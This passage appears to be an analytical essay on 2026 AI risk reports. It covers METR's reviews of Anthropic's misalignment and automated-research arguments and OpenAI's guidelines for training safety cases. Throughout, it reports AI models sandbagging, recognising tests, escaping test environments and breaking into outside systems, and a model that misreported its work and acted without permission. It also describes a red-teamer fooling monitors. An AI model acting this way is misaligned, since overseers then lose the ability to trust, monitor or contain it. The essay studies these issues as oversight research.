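METR agreed with the first claim and mostly agreed with the other two. Its main objection was that a model may not need to write down a bad intention to act on it. METR thought Opus 4 could in theory do a good deal of misaligned reasoning "instinctively", without leaving signs that Anthropic's tests would detect. It still considered this unlikely, given experience with earlier models and Opus 4's limited capabilities.

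Anthropic and METR also disagreed about sandbagging, in which a model pretends to be weaker than it is. Anthropic argued that a misaligned model would gain little from this, because the company would then use it less and give it fewer opportunities for sabotage. METR replied that such a model might prefer to hide its abilities, mislead researchers about the longer-term trend, and wait. I find METR's reply partly convincing, but it requires a model that can plan over several model generations, which is a lot to assume of one that makes obvious mistakes on hour-long tasks.

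Anthropic had argued that Opus 4 was easy for outsiders to trick, and that this was a sign it could not carry out complex plans. METR also rejected this evidence outright, because it considered being easy to trick largely unrelated to planning ability. A skilled engineer, for example, can still fall for a phishing email.

Anthropic revised the report in response to METR's review. An earlier draft of the review raised 17 minor and 6 significant issues, and the final version raised 9 minor and 3 significant ones, a few of them new. METR had more information than the public, including an unredacted copy of the report, a critical review by an internal Anthropic team, written answers to its questions and interviews with staff. It later acknowledged that it had taken many of the company's answers on trust, and that the procedure would not hold up against a developer who tried to game it.

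### Version 3 of Anthropic's policy

After a practice run, Anthropic made risk reports routine in February 2026, when it adopted version 3 of its Responsible Scaling Policy. Under earlier versions, the company's main obligation was to have certain safeguards ready when a model crossed a capability threshold. Version 3 kept thresholds but made the periodic risk report the central document. Anthropic must use each report to assess the overall risk from its models, including some it uses only internally.

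Anthropic also dropped its promise to pause if it lacked adequate safeguards. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* lists this among the critic Nathan Calvin's complaints about the company. Under Version 3, outsiders therefore learn more about the danger, but a bad finding no longer automatically leads to a halt.

The first report under the new policy came out the same month. In April, Anthropic added an assessment of a more capable model, Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic rated the risk very low but higher than for its previous models, and wrote that it would have to speed up its work on safeguards to keep risks low. The second full report followed on 14 August and covered the period to 15 July, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*.

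### The eight claims of August 2026

The 186-page August report covers three dangers: misaligned models in high-stakes settings, automated research, and chemical and biological weapons. The LessWrong post *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* points out that only the first has a formal argument. That argument mainly covers Mythos 5 and a model that Anthropic calls Model 2 and does not plan to release.

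The argument sorts misalignment by whether Anthropic already knows about it and how widespread it is. A pervasively misaligned model would have bad aims in nearly everything it does. A model with context-dependent misalignment would behave badly only in particular circumstances, for example when it believes that somebody is about to replace it. In its *Risk Report* of August 2026, Anthropic makes eight claims:

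1. **The models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities.** This is the inability part of the argument. A model that wants to cause harm still has to do so without anybody noticing.
2. **Expected harm from known misalignment is low.** Here the evidence is bad behaviour that Anthropic has already seen, which it can weigh by how often it occurs and how much damage it could do.
3. **Unknown severe pervasive misalignment is very unlikely.** Anthropic cites its experience with earlier models, its experience with training processes designed to be adversarial, the training of these particular models, and an assessment of the finished models' behaviour.
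4. **Expected harm from unknown severe context-dependent misalignment is low.** This claim is about expected harm, so Anthropic does not have to show that such misalignment is absent.
5. **Safeguards are likely to prevent a catastrophe from known or context-dependent misalignment.** Anthropic argues this separately for reversible harms inside the company, irreversible harms, and sandbagging spread so thinly over many tasks that no single piece of work looks suspicious. It considers a catastrophe through customers' use less likely than one through its own.
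6. **Safeguards are somewhat likely to prevent a catastrophe from unknown pervasive misalignment.**
7. **The threat modelling is sufficient.** In other words, Anthropic has not overlooked an important route to catastrophe.
8. **Risk from deliberately engineered misalignment is low.** This covers people who give a model harmful aims on purpose.

Some of the claims work in pairs. For pervasive misalignment, claim 3 puts an upper limit on the chance that the problem exists, and claim 6 on the chance that it then leads to disaster. To use invented figures, if the chance of misalignment were at most 2% and the chance that safeguards then failed were at most 40%, the chance of catastrophe by this route would be at most 0.8%. Claims 2 and 4 combine with claim 5 in a similar way, and claims 1 and 7 support all the others.

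Claim 3 is stronger than any one of the four kinds of evidence for it would support. Anthropic considers pervasive misalignment "unlikely" based on the evidence from earlier models, and also based on its assessment of behaviour, but only "somewhat unlikely" based on each of the other two kinds. It thinks the four together make pervasive misalignment "very unlikely". That would be reasonable if the four failed independently, but a model that is good at concealment might defeat several of them at once. Anthropic's experience with earlier models is reassuring only if it would have noticed misalignment in those models, and it used similar tests to look for it.

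Claim 6 is weaker than claim 5 because the AI models a company uses to monitor other AI models could share the same fault. Anthropic gives claim 6 less than a page, compared with about 12 for claim 3. Claim 7 gets about two pages, although a missing route would be the hardest error for a reader to find.

### Safeguards, limitations and the rating

Claims 5 and 6 depend on two broad kinds of safeguard. Anthropic monitors its agents' actions, mostly afterwards, and it restricts what they can do by isolating them, reviewing their code and protecting the models from theft. Monitoring afterwards can help against reversible harms, but the company has to prevent actions that would cause irreversible harm or catch them as they happen.

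In March 2026, METR reported a test of part of this system, in which a staff member spent three weeks inside Anthropic playing a misbehaving model. The researcher disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort, according to METR's June 2026 progress report. But the monitors had no access to the researcher's own notes and brainstorming. With that access, they would have caught the attempts almost immediately, so METR concluded that disabling or fooling them would be very hard for current models. This conclusion assumes that a model has to write down its plans, an assumption METR had questioned in its review of the pilot.

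Anthropic lists four limitations of its own argument, and each attacks identifiable claims:

- The models may have stronger covert capabilities than the company believes, which would undermine claim 1.
- Abilities and tendencies may change suddenly as models grow, so experience with earlier models would be a poor guide (claim 3).
- Evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes, so good behaviour in tests would mean less (claim 3 again, and probably claim 1).
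- Some context-dependent misalignment may be harder to find and more harmful than expected, which affects claims 4 and 5.

These are effectively defeaters, though Anthropic doesn't call them that, and it deserves credit for publishing them. Anthropic also had Claude review the assessment, which may catch errors with little effort but is hardly an independent check on whether Claude is misaligned.

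The overall rating was "low", up from "very low" in February, though Anthropic thought the evidence could still plausibly support "very low". In the February 2026 *Risk Report*, Anthropic had called this threat "sabotage" and started its argument from prior expectations, based on things like its experience with earlier models and the incentives that training creates. By August, the argument started with covert capabilities, and experience with earlier models was one of four supports for a later claim. Between the two reports, Anthropic also revised its thresholds for automated research and novel weapons, and its rules on redaction and on the dates a report covers.

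The August report also disclosed an embarrassing gap in Anthropic's safeguards against weapons risk. In May 2025, Anthropic introduced filters to stop its models from helping anyone build a biological weapon. The Next Web reports that the filters were off for 133 million contractor chats over the next 11 months. Any argument from that period that assumed the filters covered all use of the models was wrong on that point, and readers could not have known. Mowshowitz, often a severe critic of AI companies, wrote in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the document left him moderately more positive about Anthropic, because the company did not have to reveal so much.

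### METR on Claude Opus 4.6, March 2026

Before Anthropic moved to periodic reports, it wrote a separate one on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. In its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), published on 12 March, METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe was "very low but not negligible", though it thought several supporting claims were weak without more analysis and experiments.

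METR disagreed most about the alignment assessment, the set of tests meant to reveal bad tendencies. It thought that evaluation awareness might have weakened the results. It also knew of some minor misbehaviour that the assessment had missed, so there could well be more of the same kind. Both points concern how sensitive the tests are, and they make it less reassuring when the tests find no problems.

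METR acknowledged that it would have been less confident if the public had not already been using Opus 4.6 for weeks without a major incident by the time of the review. It was sensible to consider this, but it means that METR's agreement depended partly on evidence from outside Anthropic's argument, and a developer that has to decide before release does not have such evidence.

The absence of known incidents was also weaker evidence than it seemed. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic disclosed that an early version of Opus 4.6 had gained unauthorised access to another organisation's system in January 2026, during a test that a configuration error had connected to the internet. Nobody noticed until August. The incident did not occur in public use, so it does not contradict what METR wrote, but it shows that an incident can go unnoticed for seven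 months.

### METR on automated research, May 2026

METR was much more critical of the February risk report's section on automated research. In that section, Anthropic argued that there was a very low risk of catastrophe from Opus 4.6, or a weaker model, automating research in any field. METR replied that the report did not adequately support this claim.

Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of staff who used the model. METR thought the results provided little evidence about the overall risk, because the sample was small, the answer options were coarse and the framing was poor. METR had also found in its own research that it is hard to get calibrated answers to such questions. Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no", which can noticeably change the result in a small sample. For example, if three of five people answer "yes" and a sixth leaves the question blank, counting the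 blank as a "no" lowers the share of "yes" answers from 60% to 50%.

The objection to the argument's structure was more serious. Anthropic had asked whether the model could fully automate research, but AI could greatly speed up research long before that. A company whose staff work twice as fast with AI has less time to test each new model, even if people still make every important decision.

METR accepted the report's conclusion because of what people had learned since Opus 4.6 was released, and would probably have rejected it on the report's evidence alone. METR's tests suggested that the model could not do research in key fields, and nobody had publicly reported that it had automated research in any of them. Anthropic planned changes to the report after seeing the criticism. METR's second review, *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, covered those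 changes and still found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion.

### Four companies at once

A review of a company's report can cover only the questions the company chose to answer. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), METR instead made its own assessment of AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It focused on "rogue deployments", meaning agents that run without the company's knowledge or permission. The assessment covered 16 February to 16 March.

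According to URIBurner's *AI Safety Assessment* (2026), a machine-generated summary, METR found it plausible that agents of that period had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small rogue deployment. They could not have made it very robust, so a company that noticed it could presumably have shut it down. The summary also reports that monitors caught more than 80% of attempts in artificial scenarios. A monitor that catches 80% of attempts misses 200 in every 1,000. It may be adequate against a plan with many visible steps, but it is a poor defence against a single irreversible act.

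METR's four-company study did not cover the possibility that agents undermine people indirectly, for example by doing slightly worse safety research than they could. Anthropic's claim 5 includes this danger, so the study provides no independent check on that part of the claim.

### The reviews of the August report

METR published two reviews of the August report, on very different terms. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) had access only to Anthropic's internal version of the report, and they described their work as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed publication but did not. It redacted nothing and obtained only minor changes to wording and method. Mowshowitz's summary is that the reviewers criticised the methodology but agreed that the risk is low.

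For the second review, a much deeper investigation, METR spent about 11 weeks with Anthropic's internal data, from mid-August to late October, and interviewed about 15 people. In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe. But it found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research, although Anthropic had said they had not. METR also thought the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration", as quoted in KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

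This was METR's first substantial disagreement with a conclusion of Anthropic's, as the table shows.

| Published | Subject | Level of risk | Support for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Sabotage, Opus 4 and 4.1 | Agreed: very low | Mostly adequate |
| March 2026 | Sabotage, Opus 4.6 | Agreed: very low but not negligible | Several weak subclaims |
| May 2026 | Automated research, February report | Agreed, because of later evidence | Inadequate |
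| October 2026 | Misalignment, August report | Agreed: low | Methodology questioned |
| November 2026 | Automated research, August report | Agreed: low, but the models may have crossed a threshold | Public version understated the pace |

The last column suggests that Anthropic's assessments, which look reliable from the third column alone, have been right partly because the models were not yet very dangerous. While the true risk is low, a weak argument leads to the same conclusion as a strong one, and the difference will show when a model is dangerous and the company argues that it isn't.

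### How fast Anthropic is moving

METR published its findings on the pace of progress alongside the November review. The main evidence is Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines benchmark results into one score. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models, including unreleased ones, have risen about 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes METR's broader judgement that progress on well-specified tasks has roughly doubled in speed, though METR would not be surprised if the factor were 1.3 or 3.

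METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change, and attributed most of it to Anthropic's use of AI in research. 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* reports METR's best guess that this use accounts for about 80% of the present speed-up.

Anthropic's policy sets a threshold at the point where automation has plausibly doubled the pace of progress. If the pace has doubled and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, progress without AI would be at 1.2 times the old rate. AI would then have multiplied the pace by about 1.7 (2 ÷ 1.2), just short of double. If the pace has tripled, the same calculation gives about 2.1 (3 ÷ 1.4), which is above the threshold. Whether Anthropic has crossed the threshold therefore depends heavily on how "plausibly" is interpreted. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was giving her own reading, thought it already had.

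Anthropic disagreed, at least about its next release, Claude Mythos 5.2. In the system card, published within days, it again judged that the model had not met the threshold. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz argues that Anthropic could not say this with confidence after METR's report. He concedes that METR's estimate is for a slightly later model, but considers the two reasonably close in ability.

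There are good reasons to be cautious about METR's estimate. Chan and Huamani's *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid CEO's call to slowdown* reports that METR's staff disagreed on some points. The acceleration may be limited to tasks that a computer can grade. Anthropic may also have understated its earlier progress, which would make the recent rise look steeper than it was. Staff interviews and polls do not resolve the uncertainty. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that users of the most capable internal model said they were, on average, about 12 times as productive as without AI. Either other parts of the work slow the company down, or people overestimate how much AI helps them. METR had warned about such self-reports in May.

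### Redaction

Anthropic redacts text that could help someone misuse a model or that would reveal commercial secrets without enough public benefit. The redactions in the pilot were small and visible, and METR judged them reasonable. METR also persuaded Anthropic to describe in general terms some of what it had removed, including an estimate of how much more computing power had gone into Opus 4.

For the November report, METR submitted about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, including its analysis of possible bottlenecks. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, accepted that this makes METR's work harder to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that explaining what drives the speed-up would give other companies "a roadmap" to go faster.

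McCandlish's argument is reasonable, but it has the awkward consequence that the more a reviewer sees, the less of its reasoning it may be able to publish. Jurkovic and colleagues could publish their whole review because they had seen little beyond the report itself. The November team saw far more, and readers have to take much of its conclusion on trust. METR did secure the right to state whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether a finding depended on it. Readers still can't judge the redacted material itself, though a second reviewer with the same access or a regulator could.

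### Access on the developer's terms

Anthropic invited METR to review its reports, agreed on the scope of each review with it, and decided what information to share. In a small number of cases during the November investigation, Anthropic withheld relevant information that it considered too sensitive. METR accepts no payment for its reviews, but companies give it free use of their models, and it needs their goodwill to be given access again. None of this suggests that METR softened its findings. It called one report inadequate and found that another might have missed a threshold, and Anthropic let it publish both findings.

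Selection bias is a greater concern. The companies that let reviewers in are probably not the ones with the most to hide, and a company can stop the reviews when it expects a bad one. The public also sees only published reviews, so if Anthropic had vetoed the October review, readers might never have known it existed.

Preparing for an outside review can itself uncover problems. Anthropic had searched about 141,000 transcripts for cases in which Claude had broken into real systems during tests, and found three. It discovered a fourth, involving an early version of Opus 4.6, only because staff assembling transcripts for METR came across a set that the first search had missed. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, had Claude examine the 9.2 million that looked most relevant, and found nothing else as serious.

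### Evaluation awareness

Giving reviewers more access would not solve the problem that METR raised in March. If a model behaves well because it recognises a test, a reviewer who reads every transcript of that test will still see good behaviour. The reviewer will then agree with the company, and both may be wrong. Claim 3 of the August argument is especially vulnerable to this problem because its assessment of behaviour is supposed to check the other three kinds of evidence.

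Reviewers can rely more on how models behave in ordinary work, where models have less reason to suspect a test. This is one advantage of the four-company study, which looked at agents used inside companies. But a model may also mistake real work for a test. In all four of Anthropic's incidents, the testers had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but the systems it broke into were real. A model that is harmless whenever it believes the stakes are real could still do damage if it mistakes a real situation for a test.

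## Safety cases as a condition for training and release, 2026

Safety frameworks were written mainly for released models. OpenAI's 2025 Preparedness Framework required safeguards during development only at the Critical level. Its Frontier Governance Framework, published in May 2026, covers models in external use and, in some cases, internal use. In July, according to Fortune (2026), OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face and four other services that OpenAI did not name.

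The agents ran on several models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable model that OpenAI had not yet released, according to the company's disclosure, quoted in Common Dreams' *Calls for Guardrails Grow as OpenAI Discloses 'Unprecedented' Autonomous Cyber Attack*. For the test, OpenAI had made the models less likely to refuse hacking tasks, which partly turned off a safeguard that would help protect the public after release. Withholding the stronger model from release would not have prevented the break-in, because it happened during testing.

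OpenAI acknowledged in August 2026 that the risks of developing and testing models inside the company grow as the models become more capable. In 2024, Buhl and colleagues had already wanted developers to explain why a system was safe enough to develop, which included training it, as well as to deploy. Safety engineers had also criticised AI safety cases for neglecting development.

People disagreed about what had gone wrong. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute objected to the phrase "loss of human control" because the models were doing the task OpenAI had given them, scoring well on a hacking benchmark. She blamed faulty rewards and thought that few people understand how limited test environments are. On her account, a safety case for training would have to cover the rewards and the test environment as well as any goals of its own the model might have.

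A safety case would also have to cover the company's staff. OpenAI found that in late May an internal team saw agents leaving each other messages and reaching the internet without permission, but the leaders who later handled the incident did not know how significant this was.

### What OpenAI wants developers to document

On 28 September, OpenAI published guidelines for safety cases about training. OpenAI wrote that a developer should have structured safety documentation before continuing any reinforcement learning run on a frontier model. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and a grader, often another program, rewards the attempts that succeed. The guidelines cover only this stage, and The Indian Express notes that they leave out later use inside and outside the company.

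The first technical subject is alignment training. A model that earns rewards by cheating will learn to cheat, so OpenAI wants developers to check the training tasks, by hand and with AI agents, and to adjust graders to penalise cheating. Automated graders should not see the model's written reasoning, because the model could then learn to write harmless-looking reasoning while it continued to cheat, leaving monitors with less evidence of the cheating. Developers should also track how often the model recognises a test and set levels above which it cannot progress further.

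The second subject is containment. Developers should have checkpoints (copies of the model saved partway through training) try to break out of the test environment. They should also attack every service the model could reach during training, then close any gaps they find.

OpenAI recommends a live monitoring system that misses very few misaligned actions, even if it raises more false alarms. The system should alert a person on call and be able to pause the run before any harm occurs. Developers should store transcripts in a form that nobody can alter, so that investigators can trust them.

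Several senior managers should review the documentation, and any one of them should be able to veto the run. IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, a Chinese news report, lists the head or vice-president of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist. This would be stricter than OpenAI's 2025 framework, in which the Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations that the company's leadership can reject.

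The managers who lead a run would answer for its safety case and for the response to any incident, and their performance reviews would take both into account. This is meant to make the training team want the safety work done. But a head of research could be both a reviewer and one of the managers responsible for the run, so the other two vetoes matter more.

If nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert within the time limit, the run should pause automatically. Staff would then look for the root cause, write a postmortem and publish what they learned. They should also be able to trace everything the misaligned model was used for. If it had graded another model's work, for example, that second model might have learned from bad grades.

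In September, OpenAI introduced a separate process with deadlines for disclosing incidents. Any employee can flag a suspected incident. OpenAI promises to publish simple cases within six business days and those that need a minor investigation within 12, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Discloses Six New AI Safety Incidents, Says Report*. Complex cases, such as those involving other companies, can take longer.

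In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, Mowshowitz wants an attempt to count as an incident even if a safeguard blocks it or the model gives up. This seems right, because an agent that tries to reach the internet and fails reveals as much about its alignment as one that succeeds, and the developer can learn from the failed attempt before anybody is harmed.

### How close the guidelines come to a safety case

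OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and does not claim that its documentation already amounts to one. It says safety cases for AI are hard to make as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of AI capability brings new complexity.

Most of the guidelines describe good practice. A developer can show that it followed them, and following some of them produces evidence, but the developer would still have to supply the safety case's claim and argument.

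| Practice | Evidence it could produce | What the argument would still have to explain |
|---|---|---|
| Hide written reasoning from graders | Records of what each grader saw | Why the model's reasoning would then reveal a bad intention |
| Have checkpoints attack the test environment | Number of attempts and escapes | Why the finished model would not do better than the checkpoints |
| Monitor agents live | Share of staged attempts caught, and time to each alert | Why real attempts would resemble the staged ones |
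| Set a limit on how often the model recognises tests | Measured rate | Why tests are still trustworthy below that limit |

Two parts of the guidelines come closer to an argument. Staff are supposed to record dissents through a "pre-mortem", much like the imagined-failure exercise Barrett and colleagues recommended for finding defeaters. The guidelines also call for a complete account of residual risk. Mowshowitz worries about relying on lists here, presumably because they are bound to be incomplete. He considers the guidelines good aims, but doubts that a developer who met them all would have a safety case for a sufficiently advanced AI.

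A developer might argue that no agent in a training run will gain access to another organisation's systems. As evidence for its monitoring, OpenAI could cite a test in which it replayed the records of the July incident with its new monitors switched on. The monitors alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents escaped and more than 30 hours before the agents breached Hugging Face, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. In August, OpenAI gave staff 30 minutes after such an alert to establish that it was false before they were expected to pause the work. On those figures, staff would have been expected to pause the work more than a day before the breach.

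The replay is useful evidence, but it covers a single incident that OpenAI had already studied before running the test. In a real escape in September, the monitors raised an alert within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later. That response would be too slow if an agent could do irreversible damage in ten minutes.

Suppose the developer reports that checkpoints tried to escape containment 300 times and never succeeded. If the true success rate were 1%, there would be about a 5% chance of 300 failures in a row (0.99³⁰⁰). The test therefore makes a rate much above 1% unlikely, but a rate of 1% would still mean about 20 escapes if agents made 2,000 attempts during the run. The developer would need either many more test attempts or a second safeguard that does not fail for the same reasons.

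The claim also concerns a model that does not exist yet. An engineer writing a safety case for a pump can test the finished product, but a training run changes the model that the case is about, so evidence that is sound at the start might be out of date two weeks later. OpenAI's wording, "before continuing", suggests that the developer should renew the documentation during a run. A careful case would also state which test results would end the run.

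### What OpenAI has done since

In its post of 18 November, OpenAI said that it had introduced safety cases and that a model must pass a safety review before it moves from research to use by employees, and another before release. During research, OpenAI trusts the model least and relies mainly on containment and monitoring. It now trains frontier models without live internet access. In the two later stages, employees and customers give the model more access, so alignment and controls on the wider system matter more.

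The Safety Advisory Group may review these decisions, and a committee of the board oversees them. OpenAI also continually has teams of its strongest models try to reach the internet or contact agents they should be isolated from. If something goes wrong, a system called Control Room can stop further output from a research model within 35 seconds of an order, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. This control is part of the infrastructure that runs the models, so research teams do not have to build their own.

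These safeguards are expensive. In August, OpenAI estimated that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of the work it covers.

OpenAI does not appear to have published any of its safety cases for training. For 7 October to 9 November, its safety news page, *Safety*, lists a system card addendum and posts about monitoring and Control Room, but nothing presented as a safety case. Anthropic, by contrast, publishes its arguments in risk reports. Without an example from OpenAI, outsiders can't tell whether its internal documents contain an argument that a run is safe or only a record that staff completed a checklist.

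### The pauses and the shelved model

OpenAI slowed down several times in 2026. In an interview quoted by Mowshowitz, its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the August slowdown happened because unreleased models were showing "various degrees of misalignment". On 20 September, a model in training got limited internet access through a configuration error in the system that looks up web addresses. OpenAI then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days.

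That month OpenAI also shelved the release of another model, GPT-6.1 Astra. Mowshowitz reports that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told the *Wall Street Journal* that the model had done worse than its predecessor in two respects. It was less honest with users about what it had and hadn't done. It also continued with tasks without asking permission, and sometimes turned to outside tools when this might be unsafe. OpenAI hopes to train future models from the same base.

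This decision was about alignment and did not depend on the model crossing a new capability threshold. It shows that poor results in alignment tests can stop a release. But Jain described a comparison with the previous Astra, and such a comparison can show that a model has got worse without showing that the earlier one was safe enough.

Altman described the decision as a normal business one, because the model would not have been good for users. A model that lies about its work is a poor product, so OpenAI also had a commercial reason to hold it back. It will be harder for the company to hold back a model that customers would like but that it can't show to be safe.

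Anthropic announced its own pause on 30 November. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that the company has paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security can keep up with development. A pause on release reduces the risk from customers' use but does not by itself reduce the risk from models in training or in tests, where Anthropic's own agents had broken into other organisations' systems.

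### Limits for the whole industry

On the same day, OpenAI proposed limits on how far any developer's AI may exceed human abilities. Before crossing each limit, developers would have to show that their safeguards were adequate, and the limits could change as safeguards improved. Anews reports that the first limit would depend on whether developers can reliably monitor a model's behaviour. The proposal builds on a 22 November essay by Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, who wanted companies to agree on how to measure progress and how much monitoring must improve before each threshold.

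OpenAI suggests perplexity as one shared measure, alongside other tests. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the next piece of text, and lower is better. If a model gives the correct next words in a three-word passage probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, their product is 1/64. The cube root of that is 1/4, and the perplexity is the inverse, 4. On average, the model was as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely words.

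Companies can calculate this figure with little computation throughout training, but they would have to use the same text and adjust for how each model divides it into pieces. Perplexity is also an indirect measure of danger. Reinforcement learning can make a model much better at hacking without making it better at predicting text, so a limit based on perplexity alone could miss the kind of progress that led to the July break-in. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), an AI-assisted summary, notes that the proposal does not specify the first threshold or how a developer would pass it.

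The main argument for common limits is competition. OpenAI says its September pause hurt its competitive position, and that shared standards would let a company be cautious without falling behind. This fits Greenblatt's prediction that companies will not wait long for a good safety case if they have to wait alone. The proposal will therefore achieve little unless rivals accept it or a government imposes it.

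### Who would judge the case

The three people OpenAI named as holding a veto are all OpenAI managers. Mowshowitz would also give one to the board and members of the technical staff, so that the power to approve a run does not rest with one level of management. Technical staff might have noticed the warning signs in May, but a veto would have helped only if they had understood them.

Outside evaluators now have some access. On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire for assessments that it describes as "complementing our safety cases". A team of six from Apollo will spend four months testing four claims, according to Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*:

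- Training did not reward the model for subverting its developers' intentions.
- Strong tests do not lead it to do so.
- It has not tried to do so during use inside the company.
- Monitors could detect the reasoning behind any such attempt.

These are closer to the claims of a safety case than most of the September guidelines are, because evidence could disprove each one. They also partly support one another. For instance, if the fourth is false, a lack of detected attempts inside the company is much weaker evidence for the third.

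OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what it learns from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so. Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of evaluators but argues that their access falls short of the employee-level access that Altman promised in September.

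David Robinson, who led the writing of safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches before he resigned, doubts that rules alone would be enough. In an October essay, he blamed a culture of rushing from one launch to the next, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits*. Engadget's *Former OpenAI employee says AI should be regulated like nuclear power plants* reports that he wants AI companies to have the layers of redundancy found in nuclear plants and busy airports, so that one person's mistake can't cause a disaster. He also worries about evaluation awareness in alignment tests.

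A company's reviewers also decide how much risk to impose on other people. Hugging Face had no say in whether OpenAI ran its July test. Sean Heelan, whom Mowshowitz quotes, argues that OpenAI assumes training must go ahead and then tries to minimise incidents. He thinks OpenAI should first be able to guarantee that training will not interfere with anyone else's systems. Mowshowitz would accept some expected damage if it were limited and the company paid for it, but not if the damage could be catastrophic. They would therefore set different acceptance criteria for the same training run, and better evidence from OpenAI would not settle whose criteria are right.

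In September, OpenAI called for mandatory national rules based on capabilities and supported the two Californian laws on independent assessors and auditors. Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks, urges to set global rules* quotes the company as saying that international standards could provide "shared definitions of high-quality evidence". Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to set up a standards body, provisionally named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, by early 2027. Common standards would make safety cases easier to compare, but the three companies would help write the standards used to judge their own models.

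Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, has asked a court for an emergency order to halt the development of ChatGPT until a third party has approved its safeguards. Some commentators doubt that the request is compatible with the constitutional protection of free speech.
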